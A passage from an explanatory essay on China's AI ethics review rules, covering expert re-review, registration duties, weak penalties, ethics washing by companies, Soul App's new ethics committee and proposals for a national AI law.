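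The exemption would not remove the committee's own review. Han Kun noted that, under a similar exemption in the 2023 Measures, a project must still meet the ethical requirements. But expert re-review happens before the company develops the model, while a filing may happen when the product is nearly ready to launch and the company has already spent its money. A model built only for internal use falls outside the generative AI rules, so it would have no filing and would still need expert re-review.

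All of this assumes that the company admits its project is on the list. Zhou and colleagues think it is unrealistic to rely on researchers and their employers to report such projects, because some will avoid review on purpose and others will miss the deadline. A company could describe the same model as a "marketing assistant" and not mention that it predicts persuasion.

If the committee gives final approval in mid-May, it should normally carry out its first follow-up by mid-November, because projects on the list need a check every six months instead of every twelve. In August the company decides to let the model learn from live viewing figures, so it can rewrite a script while a campaign is running. This change could make the model much more persuasive, and the project leader must report it promptly. If the ethical risks have changed significantly, the company needs a new ethics review and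 expert re-review. If the project leader calls the change a minor update and the committee accepts that, two members can approve it under the simplified procedure.

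## Who answers when ethics review fails

Feng has no confirmed publication on who should answer for a failed ethics review. Administrative lawyers like her would ask who has a duty to carry out the review, who enforces that duty, what counts as a breach and what the penalty is. China's rules cover the first three reasonably well. For penalties, they mostly refer to other laws, which contain few penalties for skipping an ethics review.

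### Registration and annual reports

Under the 2023 Measures, an organisation must register its ethics committee on the science ministry's national platform within 30 days of setting it up. The entry covers the committee's membership, charter and working rules. If a project is on the list for expert re-review, the organisation must file the project plan and details of both reviews within 30 days of approval. By 31 March each year, it must report on the previous year's committee work and any listed projects. The 2026 AI Measures apply these duties to AI, require service centres to register and report as well, and have the science ministry share the entries with other authorities.

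If the Hangzhou company with the persuasive script-writing model got final approval on 15 May 2027, it would have to register the project by 14 June. But the platform won't show when a company passes off such a model as ordinary marketing software, because organisations don't register unlisted projects individually. Outsiders will also struggle to spot it, because organisations have to publish only their review rules and procedures.

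### Who investigates

The science ministry oversees research ethics nationally, and the industry ministry leads on AI. Other ministries supervise their own sectors, and provincial authorities supervise their own regions. Much of this system is still being built. In May 2026 the industry ministry announced a pilot programme for AI ethics review and services, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). It starts in provinces that host national pilot zones for AI, where officials will work out how review and support services should run.

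Anyone can complain about a breach to the organisation or the authorities. Neither document protects people who complain, so an engineer who reports her own employer takes a considerable risk.

The organisation investigates first. If the organisation or its head is the suspect, the case goes to the authority above it. A private company usually has no authority above it, so the provincial science department takes the case. Sending the case to the department is a sensible safeguard, but the company still gets to describe what happened first, and it may blame one careless engineer for a decision its managers made. For publicly funded projects, the body that manages the funding organises the investigation.

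### Skipping review, lying and ignoring a decision

Article 47 of the 2023 Measures lists the main breaches by organisations and researchers, including starting without approval, going beyond what the committee approved, getting approval with false material, forging an approval and obstructing a review. Article 48 covers committee members who dishonestly help an organisation get approval or who neglect their duties. Neither article mentions late registration, which falls under a catch-all for other violations. The 2026 AI Measures have no such list, but the 2023 Measures apply to points the AI Measures don't cover.

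An ethics committee can suspend or stop a project but can't make the company obey. If the company carries on, it is working without approval and officials can act, but the committee has no express duty to tell them. Committee members serve terms of up to five years, and the company decides whether to reappoint them.

A demand for changes has more force in the Chinese text of the 2026 AI Measures than in the English translation by Geopolitechs. The translation has "approval after modification", but the Chinese means "review again after modification" (修改后再审), as in the 2025 draft. The Hangzhou company would therefore have to take its changes back to its committee before applying for expert re-review.

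### Why the Measures can't create their own fines

Chinese ministries issue formal rules by numbered order. For example, the science ministry's rule on investigating violations in science and technology, which covers companies, researchers and expert reviewers, is its Order No. 24. The 2023 Measures instead came attached to a notice, and the 2026 AI Measures are a similar joint document, so both are ordinary ministry documents, which Chinese lawyers call "normative documents". Han Kun describes Chinese AI regulation generally as a mixture of formal rules and normative documents under a few basic statutes.

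The Administrative Penalty Law doesn't allow normative documents to create penalties. It allows formal ministry rules to create warnings, public criticism and limited fines, but only where no statute or State Council regulation covers the matter.

Organisations still have to follow the two documents. Officials apply them, and a university that depends on government grants will treat them as orders. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls the 2026 AI Measures a "trial guideline", which understates their force, since they set out what organisations must do before a project starts. But if officials punish a company, it can challenge the penalty in court and ask the judges to examine the document the penalty is based on.

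Any penalty therefore has to come from other legislation. Article 32 of the 2026 AI Measures names the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Science and Technology Progress Law.

Only the last of these is mainly about research. It forbids research that violates ethics, and lets the authorities order a correction, confiscate unlawful gains and recover public money. In serious cases they can also publicise the violation and temporarily bar the offender from publicly funded research. These penalties are a real threat to a university laboratory, but a private company that pays for its own research and hasn't sold anything yet has much less to lose. Its lawyers could also argue that skipping a review is not the same as doing unethical research.

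The other three statutes help only indirectly. The Data Security Law requires data processing to comply with social norms and ethics, as Law.asia notes, but its main fines are for breaches of security duties. Since January 2026 the Cybersecurity Law has committed the state to improving AI ethics norms, but this gives companies no specific duties. The Personal Information Protection Law has the heaviest fines, up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of a year's turnover, but they apply to misuse of personal data. If the Hangzhou company skipped its review and trained its model on comments it had no right to use, it could face a large fine for using the comments but only a correction order for skipping the review.

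| Duty | Source | How binding |
|---|---|---|
| Have an ethics review system | Science and Technology Progress Law | Binding by statute, but with no specific fine |
| Get approval, and expert re-review for listed projects | 2023 Measures and 2026 AI Measures | Binding, but any penalty must come from another law |
| Register and report each year | 2023 Measures and 2026 AI Measures | Binding, but with no specific penalty |
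| Handle personal data lawfully | Personal Information Protection Law | Binding by statute, with large fines |
| Follow the 2021 Ethical Norms | Official guidance | Not binding |

These texts don't show how often officials use the powers described in them. He Jiankui's prison sentence can't show this either, because it came years before either document existed.

### Committees on paper and ethics as publicity

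Zhao Jingwu's complaint that reviews become a formality is hard to test from the platform, because a company can satisfy the registration rules with a committee that does nothing. It can copy another company's charter, list seven names and report each March that it approved everything. An inspector would need to look for signs like approvals dated after a product's launch, identical opinions on very different projects, or missing follow-up checks. An inspector would also have good reason to read the minutes of a committee that never asks for changes, although such a committee might simply work with careful engineers.

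Yang Jin and Du Yanyong, of Tongji University in Shanghai, study how companies use ethics as publicity in *人工智能伦理漂洗现象及其治理* ("Ethics washing in AI and its governance", 2025). The philosopher Luciano Floridi adapted the idea of ethics washing from "greenwashing", in which companies exaggerate what they do for the environment. As Yang and Du describe it, a company with an ethical problem insincerely takes a step that doesn't solve it, then uses misleading information to present the step as a solution.

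They argue that greed is only part of why companies engage in ethics washing. Nobody can be sure which ethical principles work in practice, so real safeguards look like poor value to a company watching its costs. Customers and officials are worried about AI, but they know less about the product than its maker does and can't easily afford to check, so a misleading claim is a cheap way to reassure them. Ethics washing is also harder to expose than greenwashing, because people broadly agree on protecting the environment, whereas an AI company can pick whichever ethical principles it already meets.

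A false promise about privacy can directly harm a user who believes it, because she may upload medical records she would otherwise have kept to herself.

Most of their examples come from the West. When Microsoft laid off an ethics team, former members said the company's leaders had lost patience with long-term ethical questions under competitive pressure. The European Commission's expert group on trustworthy AI, which had only four ethicists among its 52 experts, removed "red lines" from its draft guidelines, including bans on lethal autonomous weapons and on scoring citizens. One drafter called the result ethics washing. These cases show that commercial interests can override ethics, but they don't show how often this happens in Chinese companies. Yang and Du observe that little is reported about how company ethics committees work or what they achieve, which is a good reason to ask questions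 but doesn't prove that any particular committee is a sham.

A company's insincerity would be a poor basis for a legal duty, because officials would have to prove what executives intended, and a sincere but useless committee leaves users just as exposed. Comparing a company's claims with its records would be easier. China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law already bans misleading commercial claims, so regulators could treat a false claim about ethics review much as the American Federal Trade Commission would. Yang and Du's remedies would help, since they want companies to disclose how they design and test for ethics, as far as trade secrets allow, and would let third parties help with supervision.

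### Soul App's committee

Soul App, a Chinese social networking company whose users can talk to each other and to AI characters, formed an AI ethics and governance committee on 23 June 2026. The Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper, 2026) reported this in *AI生态公司Soul App成立人工智能伦理与治理委员会，推动负责任的创新* ("AI company Soul App sets up an AI ethics and governance committee to promote responsible innovation").

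The committee is to set the company's ethics strategy, assess new technologies and products in advance, train staff and handle ethical incidents from detection to follow-up. Its outside members come from fields such as internet governance, ethics, sociology, youth research and law. Employees from security, algorithms, legal affairs and other departments can form working groups on particular subjects, such as the protection of minors.

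The chair is Tao Ming, Soul's chief technology officer. Tao spoke frankly about the risk that users become emotionally dependent on AI companions and about the difficulty of protecting minors. But a chief technology officer is also responsible for getting products built. The 2023 Measures require committee members to withdraw when they have a conflict of interest, and on a strict reading Tao would have to withdraw from most of the important reviews.

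The outside members may be a useful check on this. One of them, Li Qingchuan, who heads a youth research centre in Shanghai, wants AI characters to stay noticeably non-human, and wants clear ways to correct a system that misreads a teenager's emotions. Both requests are specific enough for a committee to test. In its account, The Paper doesn't say whether the committee can block a product, how many votes the outside members have, or whether the committee will publish its decisions. It also doesn't say whether this is the committee the Measures require or an additional advisory body. If it is the required one, Soul had until 23 July to register it.

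Soul also described safeguards it already had. It doesn't offer AI characters to minors, it labels the characters as AI, and in March 2026 it introduced reminders for people who spend a long time talking to them. These may well be good measures, but they came before the committee and so didn't result from its work. Not all of them are voluntary either. Since January 2023, Chinese rules have required labels on simulated conversations that could confuse the public.

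None of this shows that the committee is ethics washing, since an announcement in its first week could hardly include results. Better evidence of the committee's influence would be a product that Soul delayed or changed because the committee objected, especially if the change reduced the time people spent on the app.

### What a national AI law could add

A statute could set a penalty for skipping the review, as China already does in biology. Under its regulations on human genetic resources, a laboratory that collects genetic material without passing an ethics review can be fined between 500,000 and one million yuan, or more if it made large unlawful gains. The science ministry's 2023 rule on administrative penalties lists those regulations among the legal bases for its penalties, but it lists no equivalent for AI.

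Scholars have tried to speed up a general AI law. In 2024, Zhang, Yang and colleagues, including Zhao Jingwu, drafted an *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* for legislators to consider, though the draft has no official standing. Several of the drafters also contributed to a 2024 symposium on whether an AI law was necessary and feasible. The journal's editors noted that most scholars now wanted faster legislation but still disagreed about its aims, structure and specific rules. The 2022 Opinions had already called for quicker law-making on the ethics of science and technology, but no official draft has appeared yet.

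If companies were fined for skipping review, the easiest way to avoid the fine would be to hold a sham review. Legislators would therefore need to penalize sham reviews more heavily than missing ones and find a way to detect them. They could require committees to tell the authorities when a company ignores their decisions, protect employees who complain, and make companies publish a short summary of each decision on a listed project. Under Wang Shao's principle of proportionate liability, registering a week late would carry a much lighter penalty than forging an approval.

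China could do most of this without a full AI statute. The rules on human genetic resources are a State Council regulation, and the State Council could issue a similar one for AI ethics review. Zhi and Liu's warning against legislating too early also has less force here than it does for fairness or well-being, because legislators don't need to decide what fairness means to set a fine for failing to hold a genuine review.
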